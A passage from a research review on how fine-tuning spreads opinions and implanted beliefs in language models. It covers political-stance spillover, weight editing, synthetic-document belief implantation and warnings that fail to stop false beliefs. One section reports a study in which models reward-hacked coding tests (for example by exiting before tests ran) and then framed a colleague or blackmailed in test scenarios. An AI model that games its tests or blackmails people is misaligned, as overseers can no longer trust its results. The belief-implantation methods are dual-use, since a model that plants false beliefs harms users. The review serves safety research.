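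More ordinary material also caused unwanted shifts. Economics answers written to be balanced moved the model slightly to the right (−0.05). Fifty answers in the voice of a human-resources consultant moved it 0.15 to the left, nearly as much as the left-leaning economics answers did. Graham and colleagues also used question-and-answer text from think tanks, including a left-leaning set on the minimum wage, gun policy and immigration that moved the model 0.11 to the left on average and 0.17 on politics outside the West.

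### Team names and answer letters

*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) used the barest training data. Every record asked for the assistant's favourite sports team, and every answer was just a team's name. Terry trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B on 99 teams from the American South and another on 98 from coastal states. He then asked both to rate, from 0 to 9, their support for eight political causes and organizations and their concern about climate change. He expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal.

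Both copies changed, but their answers mostly resembled each other and showed no overall partisan direction. Both supported gun rights more than the original model did, and both also supported abortion. They often rated support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 0, where the original gave 5. The original put at least 95 percent of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions, while the fine-tuned copies spread theirs much more widely.

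Terry also asked the models to explain their most unusual ratings. After rating gay marriage at 1 out of 9, the Southern copy sometimes said that it didn't support gay marriage. At other times it said it had meant to answer 9, or called marriage equality a basic human right. The original model almost always justified its ratings coherently. A model that states an opinion but can't defend it probably doesn't believe it. Terry suggests that the copies may simply have become less coherent, or may have learned to give opinions where the original declined to.

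The data may have encouraged this. Each copy was trained on roughly a hundred different answers to the same question, which teaches a model to spread its probability over many answers. The music models were trained on a hundred different questions, all answered as one person might answer them.

Opinions learned from bare answers can spread in a more orderly way. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on answer letters for opinion-poll questions, weighted by how many Americans had chosen each option. On one question about education spending, for example, 54 percent had called it a top priority and 4 percent had opposed it. On questions the model hadn't seen, the average distance between its answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Jo found that what the model learned on one topic carried over to another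 if the two were related, as politics is to trust in institutions. The letters gave no reasons, so the model must have relied on connections between opinions that it already had from pretraining or found in the pattern of answers.

### Where the stance sits in the network

If training a model on one topic changes its answers on others, some part of the network presumably affects answers on all of them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for such a part in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their training data covered crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science, and paired each question with a short left-leaning answer and a short right-leaning one. The published sample answers include brief reasons, so this study didn't train on bare conclusions either.

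For each topic, the researchers trained one copy of a model on the left-leaning answers and another on the right-leaning answers. They ran both copies on the same text and measured how much each neuron's output differed between them (a neuron is a single unit in the network). They called a neuron *general* if it was among the most changed for all six topics, and *topic-specific* if it was among the most changed for a given topic but not for all six. About 4.35 percent of all neurons were general and about 0.65 percent were topic-specific, so nearly nine in ten of the most changed neurons were shared by every topic. Most lay in the layers nearest the output.

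Zhang and colleagues tested whether these neurons affect the stance by recording their activity in a right-leaning copy and inserting it into the original model while that model generated text. Inserting the general neurons' activity moved the original model to the right on all topics, while inserting the topic-specific neurons' activity moved it mainly on their own topic.

Zhang and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with the general neurons frozen. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average spillover to other topics fell from 0.63 to 0.42 on their scale, while freezing randomly chosen neurons didn't reduce it. They describe this as a reduction of about 20 percent, which matches the absolute drop of 0.21, but the drop is about a third of the original spillover. The other two thirds remained, so either other neurons also carry a general stance or the training affected other topics in another way.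 The general neurons could encode a broad political principle, a conservative or progressive character, or a tone of voice that goes with either, and this result doesn't show which.

### Conversations and documents

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* compares training on liberal or conservative conversations with training on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. Models trained on the conversations changed less as questions moved further from politics, but the training still affected their results on a later test of gender bias. The documents changed models' attitudes on the subjects they covered but had no effect beyond those subjects. The paper concludes that stated preferences carry over to actions more readily than beliefs implanted as facts.

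Informative text isn't always the better way to change a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues' explanatory documents improved their models' conduct, but here, models took in claims about factory farming and behaved as before, while conversations that mostly expressed opinions changed behaviour on a task that wasn't part of the training. For a contested claim, though, the narrower effect could be better. A developer who wants a model to hold a view on minimum wages, and no new views on gender, should prefer text whose effects don't spread to other topics.

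The difference in topics may explain some of this result. "Liberal" and "conservative" each refer to a set of opinions on many topics, including gender, but opinions about medical overdiagnosis don't belong to any such set.

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) found the opposite ranking. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on either documents or question-and-answer pairs that favoured concern for animals. On a test of reasoning about animal welfare, the model trained on documents scored 77 percent and the model trained on question-and-answer pairs scored 40 percent. The documents also increased compassion towards humans. However, the documents supplied 5.12 million tokens of relevant training text and the answers only 0.19 million, and the documents' advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. In a separate comparison after further training, the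 model trained on animal-welfare documents scored 55.7 percent and a model trained on documents about urban density scored 44.8 percent, so training on documents in general doesn't account for the whole effect.

The documents' subject may matter more than their format. Brazilek and Tidmarsh's documents claimed that an AI assistant trained to be helpful, harmless and honest will come to feel empathy for other species without being taught to. Li and colleagues' documents also described how the model itself should behave, whereas documents about factory farming or the gig economy describe the world. Perhaps documents change behavior mainly when the model can learn from them what kind of assistant it is. A chat record always provides that kind of evidence, because the opinion is in the assistant's own voice. Nobody seems to have tested this by varying the subject of the documents while keeping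 their format and length fixed.

### A type of speaker or a principle

There are two main explanations for how an opinion on one topic spreads to others. The model may treat the training answers as evidence about who is speaking, and then answer everything as that sort of person would. Pretraining would encourage this, since guessing what kind of person wrote a text helps predict the rest of it. Alternatively, the model may extract a general principle from the answers and apply it to other topics.

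The music results are hard to explain by a principle, since the merits of country music don't imply a view on prison sentences. But country fans and hip-hop fans differ politically on average, and the pretraining text would reflect that. An experiment on food safety also suggests that models generalize from the kind of person who seems to be speaking. Graham and colleagues trained one model on accurate answers in a scientist's voice, and another on answers meant to keep the same content in the voice of a wellness magazine. They then tested both with users who described dangerous delusions or plans, such as skipping chemotherapy. On a scale where 1 means fully pushing back, the original model scored 0.74, the model trained on the scientist's answers 0.82, and the one trained on the wellness answers 0.58. The match isn't perfect, because in the published example the wellness answer drops much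 of the technical detail. Still, both sets were factually sound, and only the wellness set made the model more willing to go along with false beliefs.

The effect of tone was less clear in economics. Rewriting the right-leaning answers as ordinary chat replies, with every argument kept, reduced the average shift in the judge's scores from −0.20 to −0.13. That would fit the speaker explanation, since an ordinary assistant is a less distinctive character than an academic economist. But when the models chose between a left-coded and a right-coded option, with no judge involved, the same rewriting increased the drop in left-coded choices from 27 to 37 percentage points. The academic style may have partly influenced the judge's scores.

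There is also some evidence that arguments about markets may have spread to other topics partly through the principle behind them. The Political Compass is a questionnaire that scores economic and social views separately from −10 to +10, with negative numbers meaning left-wing on the economic scale and libertarian on the social scale. The original model scored −8.4 on the economic scale and −8.1 on the social scale. The right-leaning economics model in the ordinary chat tone moved to +1.4 and −6.0, so most of its change was economic. The country-music model moved to +3.4 and +6.1, changing more on social questions than on economic ones. This evidence is weak because economic questions are close to the training topic, and because balanced answers moved the economic score slightly more than right-leaning ones did among the models in the academic tone. The economics model's scores also fit a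 familiar type of person, a free-market economist with liberal social views, so a principle is not needed to explain them.

Some of the spread fits neither explanation. When asked about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork or stir a drink, the models trained on right-leaning economics gave answers like "right", "clockwise" and "starboard" 54 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the original model and about 41 percent for the left-leaning models. These answers don't follow from any economic principle, and conservatives aren't known to prefer them. Graham and colleagues suggest that the cause is a shallow association between words.

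A model trained on verdicts with arguments may still learn to imitate a kind of speaker instead of learning a principle, because people's reasons also reveal who they are. The labour-cost argument against a large minimum-wage rise sounds like something a business-school economist would say. The argument that such a rise would put the poorest out of work, so the state should top up their wages instead, sounds more like something a person on the left would say. The cheese experiment showed that stated reasons can steer generalization, but they might do so by changing who seems to be speaking.

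### Evidence that would separate them

Test questions would need to include cases where the principle behind an opinion implies a different answer from the one a typical holder of that opinion would give. A model that had learned from the labour-cost argument that prices set above the market level reduce sales should oppose guaranteed minimum prices for crops, while a model imitating a rural conservative might well support them. A single left-right political score can't detect this difference, so the test would have to record the answer to each question.

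A second experiment would vary the speaker and the argument independently while keeping the verdict that a large rise reduces low-skilled employment. The assistant would introduce itself as a union organiser in half of the records and as a restaurant owner in the rest. Each half would include records with the labour-cost argument, records with the argument for topping up wages, and records with no argument. A separate model would be trained on each of the six combinations. The model would be inferring a speaker if its views on crime and the environment followed the self-description regardless of the argument, and a principle if its views on crop prices and wage subsidies followed the argument regardless of the self-description. Both could happen at once. The records without arguments would show which kind of speaker, if any, the bare verdict suggests.

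Researchers could also look inside the network for the cause of the spread. Graham and colleagues leave the cause open but suggest testing whether a single internal identity produces it. Using Zhang and colleagues' method, an experimenter could start by taking the general neurons' activity from a model trained on right-leaning answers about the economy, inserting it into another model, and asking that model about music, hobbies and home towns. If its answers shifted toward liking country music, that would suggest that those neurons encode a kind of person, since no view about markets requires that taste.

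## Belief editing and whether a model holds the claim it was taught

Even when training on a claim changes a model's answers on many other topics, it can be unclear whether the model holds the claim. A model can repeat a claim without holding it. For example, it might answer "yes" every time it is asked whether a large rise in the minimum wage reduces low-skilled employment, then write a hotel chain's staffing plan as if wages had no effect on hiring. The most detailed tests of the difference between repeating and holding a claim come from work on belief editing, which means changing what a trained model treats as true.

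*Believe It or Not* uses the term *belief depth* for how far an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge. A deeply held claim is general (the model uses it in tasks that never mention it), robust (the model keeps it after reasoning for longer or being challenged), and represented internally much as true statements are. These tests don't depend on whether the claim is true, so researchers could apply them to a model trained on either side of the minimum-wage dispute.

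### Editing a single fact in the weights

Some methods change a fact by altering the model's weights directly, without any training text. They write the fact as a subject s, a relation r and an object o, and replace the object:

> (s, r, o) → (s, r, o*)

For example, s could be France, r "capital", o Paris and o* Rome. The format has no place for a reason, so it gives the model only a conclusion.

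Editors such as ROME and AlphaEdit treat a weight matrix W inside the network as a lookup table. When the model reads the subject, earlier layers produce a vector k, called the key. Multiplying it by W gives another vector, the value, which later layers use to produce the object. The editor works out a value v* that would lead to the new object, then looks for a change Δ to the weights such that

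> (W + Δ)k ≈ v*

AlphaEdit also requires ΔK₀ = 0, where K₀ holds the keys of facts it should preserve, so that looking up those facts gives the same values as before.

These equations do not account for the implications of the new fact. A question that involves the fact in a different way may produce a different key, and the model may then answer as if the edit had not been made.

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for this problem. If an editor changes the team Lionel Messi plays for, the model should also change its answers about his league and probably his country of residence, but not about his mother. Four of the paper's six checks cover facts that should change: those that follow from the edit by a logical rule (if A is B's sibling, B is A's), those that combine the edit with a fact about the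 new object (here, the new team), those that combine it with a fact about another subject, and the edited fact itself when the subject is called by another name. The other two check that the model keeps other correct answers to the same question and unrelated facts about the same subject.

The scoring was generous because it left out edits that had failed outright and questions the model had got wrong before the edit. Even so, average accuracy for the weight editors ranged from 38 to 66 percent. Accuracy was high when questions used other names for the subject but much lower when they tested logical rules. On GPT-J, ROME passed 53.8 percent of the logical checks for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 percent for popular ones, which have many more facts connected to them.

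In samples of 200 failed checks from each of three models edited with ROME, the model had kept its old answer in 20.5 to 27 percent. In the rest, it gave a new wrong answer, produced unrelated text or said something like "unknown". Putting the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that" worked much better than ROME, scoring 29 points higher on the LLaMA model. So that model could often work out the consequences of a fact it had just read, but editing the fact into its weights didn't make it do so.

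Newer editors have not solved the problem. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editors on GPT-J, including ROME and the newer AlphaEdit. On average, the editors correctly updated 62.5 percent of the related facts that should have changed and corrupted 64.7 percent of the facts that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit correctly updated slightly more than average (66.8 percent) but also corrupted more (71.2 percent). Huang and colleagues' method plans changes to a fact and its neighbours together, and skips the edit if the plan looks likely to fail. It improved on earlier methods by at least 7 percent on both kinds of measure.

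That method needs a list of neighbouring facts, which is hard to draw up for a contested claim. Fixed rules connect facts about a person's mother to facts about their siblings, but no such rule determines whether a model that believes a large minimum-wage rise causes job losses should also expect higher restaurant prices. The labour-cost argument implies that it should, because employers pass on some of the cost, but the bare conclusion implies nothing about prices. An argument therefore supplies some of the neighbouring facts that a subject, relation and object leave out.

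### Training on the consequences

Another approach is to put the consequences into the training data. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) wanted a model to be *coherent*, meaning that the statements it assigns high probability to are compatible with one another, and *complete*, meaning that it also assigns high probability to whatever those statements imply.

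Their procedure starts with a seed statement. The model writes further statements that the seed implies or that contradict it, and estimates how likely each statement is to be true. The procedure then picks the most probable consistent set of truth values and fine-tunes the model on the statements that come out true:

> T* = argmax c(T) Πⱼ p(tⱼ | rⱼ)

Here rⱼ is a statement, tⱼ is its truth value (true or false) and T is the set of all the truth values. c(T) is 1 if the set is consistent and 0 otherwise. Consistency requires that if the seed is true, its implications are true and its contradictions are false.

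Suppose the seed is that a large minimum-wage rise reduces low-skilled employment, and the model assigns it a probability of 0.6. The model assigns 0.5 to an implication, that cancelling a large planned rise would leave more low-skilled people in work, and 0.7 to a contradiction, that large rises leave employment unchanged. The score is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.09 if the seed is treated as true and 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.14 if it is treated as false, so the procedure rejects the seed despite its probability of 0.6. On a contested claim, this version's verdict would therefore depend on the probabilities the model already assigns. A developer who wants to teach a chosen verdict can instead fix the seed as true, and the procedure then discards any generated statement that conflicts with it.

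Akyürek and colleagues used the fixed-seed version to teach Llama 2 7B invented changes to facts, then asked questions that required combining a change with other knowledge. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | 10 changes | 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the changes alone | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| Weight editing with MEMIT, a successor to ROME | 11.1 | 0.6 |
| Training on implications | 20.0 | 8.1 |
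| Training on implications that draw on related facts | 41.7 | 12.3 |

For the last row, the model first recalled facts related to the change and then combined them with the change. Accuracy was still low with 1,000 changes, and the procedure generated implications of each change but not further implications of those. Later methods still train on implications that a model generates. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026), a model lists implications of a passage, and the training set combines up to 30 of them with the passage.

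However, implications differ from reasons. The claim about the minimum wage implies that cancelling a rise would save jobs, whereas the point about labour costs is a reason to believe the claim. Training on implications teaches a model a verdict and its consequences without any argument for the verdict, so it is a serious alternative to argument training. If it made the model's answers about hotels and hospitals just as consistent with each other, the developer wouldn't need the argument for that purpose.

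Some of the benefit may come from variety rather than the implications themselves. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3 models invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked questions such as whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict scoring required the right conclusion (it would melt), while lenient scoring also accepted an answer that merely stated the fact. Models trained on the same statement in two fixed formats could state the fact but often failed to use it, and their lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 points higher than their strict accuracy. With 24 varied examples, including restatements, questions and consequences, the gap was only 3 to 4 points.

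O'Neill and colleagues then removed the worked consequences and trained only on 24 varied prompts that asked for the fact itself. The gap still fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points. If one model is trained on a single repeated verdict and another on many differently worded arguments, a difference between them could therefore come from the variety rather than the arguments. This is another reason to vary the questions in the verdict-only records.

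Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, found less benefit from rewording. They taught models 75 hypothetical news items and tested whether the models could work out what followed from them. For a 14-billion-parameter model, paraphrases of the news did not help, implications did, and question-and-answer pairs helped most. The two studies differ in their models, facts and training examples. Park and colleagues' paraphrases were also plain statements, whereas O'Neill and colleagues used prompts that called for an answer, so practice at answering may matter more than new wording.

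Park and colleagues also found that the layout of a record can cancel the benefit. When they put the news item before a question and answer about it in the same conversation, the model learned almost nothing. They argue that the model can work out the answer from the news it has just read, so predicting the answer provides little training signal. Argument-first training has the same problem when the argument gives away its verdict. A developer who wants a model to learn what follows from a claim should probably put the claim and its consequences in separate records.

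### The synthetic document pipeline

Synthetic document fine-tuning combines variety, consequences and reasons. *Believe It or Not* used the following pipeline:

1. Write a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. It includes background, corroborating reasoning and implications.
2. Have a language model list types of document that could reinforce the context, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks, and then ideas for specific documents of each type.
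3. Have the model write each document, then criticise and revise it.
4. Add a short tag to the start of each document, without training the model to predict the tag, and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the trained model tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
5. Fine-tune an existing chat model on the mixture. The main experiments used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each.

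The universe context matters most for the question of reasons. One such context supports the false claim that financial traders unconsciously prefer prices linked to the Fibonacci sequence, a series of numbers that often appears in nature. It explains the preference as the result of the brain favouring natural proportions, and supports this with invented brain scans and an invented analysis of 14 million trades. It adds that trading firms now build the effect into their algorithms. A model trained on documents based on this context therefore gets arguments for the claim as well as the claim itself.

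A context for the minimum-wage claim could explain labour costs, describe employers replacing staff with machines and report the studies that found job losses. The developer wouldn't need to invent evidence, but would have to decide whether to mention Dube's estimate.

### Which claims models came to use

The main experiments implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were egregiously false, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Others were subtle technical falsehoods or false accounts of recent events from before or after the model's pretraining cutoff.

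The researchers compared training on documents with two other methods. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective one. For weight editing with AlphaEdit, they split the universe context into single-sentence facts and edited these into the model one by one. The edits therefore included much of the supporting material.

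They tested generality in three ways. For a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the tests looked like this:

| Test | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream task | Whether the model acts on the claim | Write code for a smart oven |
| Causal implication | Whether it expects a direct consequence | Describe heat-safety rules in commercial bakeries |
| Fermi estimate | Whether it uses the claim in a rough calculation | Estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget |

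A second language model judged whether each answer matched the false claim or the true one, and the researchers excluded ambiguous answers. Models taught by prompts or documents generally used the false claims in all three tests, though less reliably when the claims were egregiously false. Models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not use them, and making more edits per claim did not consistently improve the results.

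AlphaEdit's failure shows that including the supporting material isn't enough if the model learns it as separate facts. The researchers also found that the method is poorly suited to long sentences. AlphaEdit takes its key from the last token of the subject, where the network's activity also reflects everything earlier in the sentence. If the sentence includes enough context to make sense, the edit can therefore attach the new fact to that context instead of the subject. This would make it difficult to edit in a claim such as "In a town where one firm employs most workers, a moderate rise in the minimum wage may increase employment."

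In one published answer, the model trained on the Fibonacci documents was asked to improve a trading algorithm. It built the false theory into the code, cited the invented researcher behind it, and added a setting for "neural activation", apparently taken from the story about brain scans. So the model had learned the supporting story as well as the claim, and used both in a practical task. The request mentioned, though, that traders seemed to cluster their orders at certain percentage levels, which made the theory easy to bring up.

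Good answers on these tests don't prove that a model holds a claim, since a prompted model can do just as well by following instructions. But under pressure, prompted models often gave up the claim, while document-trained models mostly kept it.

The researchers also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to separate true from false statements of general knowledge. They then applied the probes to the implanted claims. After either prompting or document training, the probes mostly classed the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, except when the implanted claims were egregious.

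A stricter test implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers trained a probe to find a single direction in the network's activity that separated false facts from true ones, including facts the probe hadn't seen in training. The probe identified most of the false facts. The exceptions were all the false events from after the pretraining data ended and three of the five from before then. A detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves the false facts, because a probe might pick up a quirk of the synthetic documents, such as their frequent use of words expressing surprise.

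Probes can also test whether an implanted claim changes related beliefs. In a small study of two Llama 3 models, training on false documents always raised the probability that the probe assigned to the target claim, but it changed statements that should have followed from the claim less reliably. These related statements became more probable after all three false claims in the 3-billion-parameter model, but clearly did so after only one in the 8-billion-parameter model. When the larger model learned the false baking instructions, the target's probability rose by 0.38 while that of related statements fell by 0.02. The results are rough, with only 20 statements of each kind per claim, but they are a reason to test a claim's consequences separately from the claim.

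### Which features of the documents matter

Several ablations, experiments that change one feature of the training data at a time, bear on whether reasons help a model hold a claim.

The most informative experiment varied the diversity of the documents while keeping their number at 40,000. The training sets ranged from one made entirely of paraphrases of the universe context to one with documents written from many different prompts. Diversity hardly affected answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved performance on the tests of generality. The paraphrases presumably kept the context's reasoning, since they restated the same text. So a model can be trained on the case for a claim thousands of times, learn to state the claim and still make little use of it elsewhere. A developer who writes one argument about labour costs and rewords it 40,000 times may get the same result.

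The finding mentioned earlier, that agreement with the universe context and direct reinforcement of it matter more than realism, came from revising poor documents. These were vague, contradicted the context in places and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". A document can directly reinforce the context by restating its reasons as well as its conclusion, so the finding does not necessarily favour assertion over argument.

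Belief was about equally strong whether the documents cited well-known people and institutions, fictional ones or none at all. This suggests that, for a contested claim, attributing the labour-cost argument to a famous economist would add little. Unknown sources didn't weaken the models' belief, although a careful reader might trust them less. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

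Finally, the researchers wrote plain expository text that reinforced the claim directly, without framing it as a fictional document. This worked less well than the documents, even with the same number of tokens. An explanation of why employers cut jobs might therefore teach a model less than the same explanation spread over news reports, textbook pages and business plans. But synthetic chats worked about as well as the documents when the model trained on the user's messages as well as the assistant's.

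None of these experiments separates the effect of argument from the effect of assertion. All the training sets came from universe contexts that contained both, and no arm removed the reasoning while keeping the claim, the variety of documents and the amount of text the same. Such an arm would use documents that take the claim for granted in many settings without explaining it. If it produced the same belief depth as the full pipeline, arguments would be unnecessary for that depth, and variety and repetition would be its likely cause.

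The experiments also did not test normative beliefs, as the researchers acknowledge. All 24 claims were factual and false, so the results extend more naturally to whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment than to whether a government should raise it. The employment claim might be fairly easy to implant, because models adopted claims more readily when they already found them plausible, and informed people find both sides of this dispute plausible.

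### A justification that did not guide later learning

A model can also do well on tests of belief depth even when the implanted belief doesn't guide what it learns later. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this sometimes behave worse in general, perhaps because pretraining has linked cheating with other bad conduct. Telling a model during training that the cheating is acceptable can prevent this broader misbehavior. Jose and Stastny asked whether training a model beforehand on documents that justify reward hacking could have the same effect.

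Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents (roughly 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. The documents argued for this view at length. A sample magazine article compares a model that finds loopholes to an auditor looking for fraud and to a security tester hired to break into a company's systems.

The documents seemed to work. Compared with the original model, the trained model more often expressed the new view when asked directly, applied it in related tasks and kept it when challenged. It also judged examples of its own cheating more favourably.

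Jose and Stastny then trained the model by reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The prompt included hints about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test could run. Afterwards, they measured misconduct in unrelated scenarios, including one where the model could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. The table shows average scores. Higher scores mean worse behaviour.

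| Model | Before learning to cheat | After learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Without the documents | 0.265 | 0.298 |
| With the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 |

These scores leave out a blackmail test on which the documents alone had raised misconduct from almost 0 to about 0.9. With or without that test, models that had read the justification behaved worse than cheating models that had not. The justification did work when it was given in the training prompt instead of learned from documents beforehand. A short statement there that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour kept misconduct close to the level of models that never learned to cheat.

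Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the existing link between reward hacking and bad behaviour. Articles that explain why cheating is acceptable still mention it alongside AI safety problems thousands of times. A document that rebuts the labour-cost argument might similarly strengthen a model's association between minimum wages and job losses, especially if it describes those losses for several paragraphs.

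Another set of about 19,000 documents did influence later learning. They claimed that models which exploit loopholes also tend towards consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its outcomes. After the same kind of reinforcement learning, the model gave more consequentialist reasons on ethical questions than before. The increase was much smaller in a model that had learned to cheat without training on these documents. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association that guides later learning, but do not easily override one established in pretraining. The cheese experiment fits this account, since Li and colleagues' models probably had no strong prior link between cream cheese and affordability.

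The account doesn't explain everything, since a model that learns to bake cakes at 450°F has also overridden something it learned in pretraining. But the cake experiments measured what models said and did after training on the documents, and Jose and Stastny's model passed tests of the same kind. Nobody checked whether the cake model's new belief would influence what it learned from later training, so the successful implants might have the same weakness.

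Besides differing in whether the association was new, the two sets of documents in *Shallow Beliefs* also make different kinds of claims. The consequentialism documents describe how certain models behave, while the others mainly argue for how people should judge a behaviour. Descriptions may shape later learning more easily than evaluations do. Jose and Stastny used one base model and one training environment, and they acknowledge that their control doesn't show what made the difference. None of their documents called reward hacking acceptable without giving reasons, so the experiment can't show whether the arguments worked better or worse than assertions would have.

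A model taught a contested claim may state it and defend it well while older associations still determine what the model learns next. Pretraining data includes years of debate about minimum wages and jobs, so documents arguing that large increases don't reduce employment would have to override strong associations. Researchers could test whether they do by training a model on those documents, continuing its training on a restaurant chain's staffing records, and then asking it about other employers. Repeating the experiment with documents that only assert the view would show whether the argument had any lasting effect on what the model learned.

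## Training text that presents both sides

An honest case for a contested claim includes objections, hedges where the evidence is weak, and the names of the people who hold each view. Most documents in belief-editing experiments lack these features because they are written to make a model accept a claim. If a model learned these features along with the claims, a developer could teach it about the minimum-wage dispute without teaching it to favor one side. But the model might learn the claims and lose the objections, hedges and attributions.

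### Fabricated claims with warnings attached

*Believe It or Not* had observed that a disclaimer at the top of a document does little to stop a model from believing the contents. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) tested this much more thoroughly in *Negation Neglect*. They invented six claims, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100-metre gold medal at the 2024 Olympics, and for each one generated thousands of varied documents that treated it as true. They added several sentences before and after each document, warning that the contents were false and that nobody should believe them.

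They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B for each claim and asked each copy 50 questions, some designed to catch models that were only parroting. The table shows how often the answers treated the claim as true, averaged over the six claims.

| Condition | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 2.5% |
| After training on documents without warnings | 92.4% |
| After training on documents with warnings | 88.6% |
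| Documents with warnings placed in the prompt, no training | 15.3% |

The warnings lowered belief in the claims by less than four percentage points. The model could interpret the warnings, since it mostly rejected the claims when the same documents were in its prompt (last row). Adding a reminder before and after every sentence that mentioned a claim made little difference.

Two other changes reduced belief in the false claims. When the warnings also gave the true version of events, such as the name of the real winner, belief fell to 39.9 percent. Writing new documents with the denial inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", worked best. Belief was then 0 percent for one of the two claims tested and 7 percent for the other, that an invented man was a dentist. The model denied this in open-ended answers but still wrote "dentist" when asked to fill in a gap. Belief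 in this claim fell to 1.6 percent when the researchers stopped training the model to predict words about dentistry, so repeated mention of the job had apparently linked it to the man.

Mayne and colleagues also found this effect on a smaller model with four labels other than denials, including statements that the story was fiction and that the claim had a 3 percent probability of being true. Belief rose from 12 percent to above 97 percent with every label. This is discouraging for contested claims, because an honest account of a dispute relies more on hedges than on denials.

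Models can pick up behavior in the same way. One model was trained on chats that showed misbehavior along with a warning never to respond like that, and it misbehaved about as often as when it was trained without the warning. This did not happen with every model.

### Why the label gets lost

Mayne and colleagues attribute the effect to an inductive bias, a tendency of training to settle on one solution when several fit the data equally well. They tested this with the claim that Mount Vesuvius erupted in 2015. They first trained a model on the documents with repeated warnings and on 150 questions whose answers didn't accept the eruption. The model learned to predict the documents while still denying the eruption in chats. Its loss on unseen documents fell from 2.00 to 1.12, the same as without the extra answers. But when they removed those answers and continued training on the documents,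 the model's belief in the eruption rose quickly.

A model can fit the text without believing the claim, but it doesn't stay that way under ordinary training. As in *Believe It or Not*, models came to believe the most plausible claims most easily, which is a bad sign for contested claims. The researchers don't know what causes this bias.

An online post, *we should study the analogy between inoculation prompting*, treats the effect as a failure to learn a condition. In the notation used earlier, the difference is:

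> *What training raises*: p(claim | warning)

> *What the test measures*: p(claim | question)

The same weights produce both probabilities, and nothing in the documents penalizes the model for making the claim without the warning. The post compares this with backdoors, behaviours that a model should show only when a trigger such as a password appears. Developers usually train a backdoor with examples without the trigger too. The equivalent for a disputed claim would be to add direct questions with answers that report its status. The Vesuvius experiment suggests that those answers have to stay in the training mix.

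### Objections and follow-ups

Some readers of *Negation Neglect* pointed out that pretraining data is full of fiction, yet models correctly treat Harry Potter as fictional. One reply is that many documents plainly describe Harry Potter as a series of books and films. One of the researchers also recalled an unpublished test in which half of the documents supported a claim and half denied it in the same sentence that stated it. Belief in the more outlandish claims ended near zero. That mixture resembles a two-sided training set, but those claims were already implausible given what the model had learned before, which wouldn't be true of claims about the minimum wage.

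Other readers suspected that the results came from the training method, which adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model and used a narrower set of texts than pretraining does. The results held when the researchers varied the number of added weights, but full training has not been tried. A more philosophical objection was that an emphatic denial is evidence that somebody believes the claim. That can't explain why "X is not Y" worked so much better than "the following is false: X is Y", since both are denials.

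In a small, preliminary follow-up by one reader, flatly calling the document false again had little effect, but attributing it to a known fiction author, or adding a credible expert's denial of about the same length, significantly weakened belief. The reader had expected framings that resemble ordinary text to work better than a bare logical negation, but later attributed much of the variation between warnings to phrasing, because any mention of athletics or medals seemed to matter a good deal. Denials may therefore work better when they name the specific claim they deny, regardless of who makes them.

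In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) changed the training procedure instead of the text. He first had a model answer questions with a prompt explaining that the relevant document was fictional. He then trained a small add-on network to adjust the weight updates from ordinary fine-tuning, so that a model trained on the document alone would answer the same way. The add-on also worked on new documents. With the add-on, Qwen3-8B called the planted claims fictional about 91 percent of the time, compared with about 9 percent when the documents carried written warnings.

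Another version taught the model that the documents came from a safety test by the research group Redwood Research. The model mentioned this origin mostly when a question was about whether something was real, and never on neutral questions. To treat a dispute honestly, a model similarly needs to know both a claim and its source, and to mention the source when it matters. But Penman tested only one fairly small model, and the method stopped working at lower learning rates.

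### Sources and hedges that models do learn

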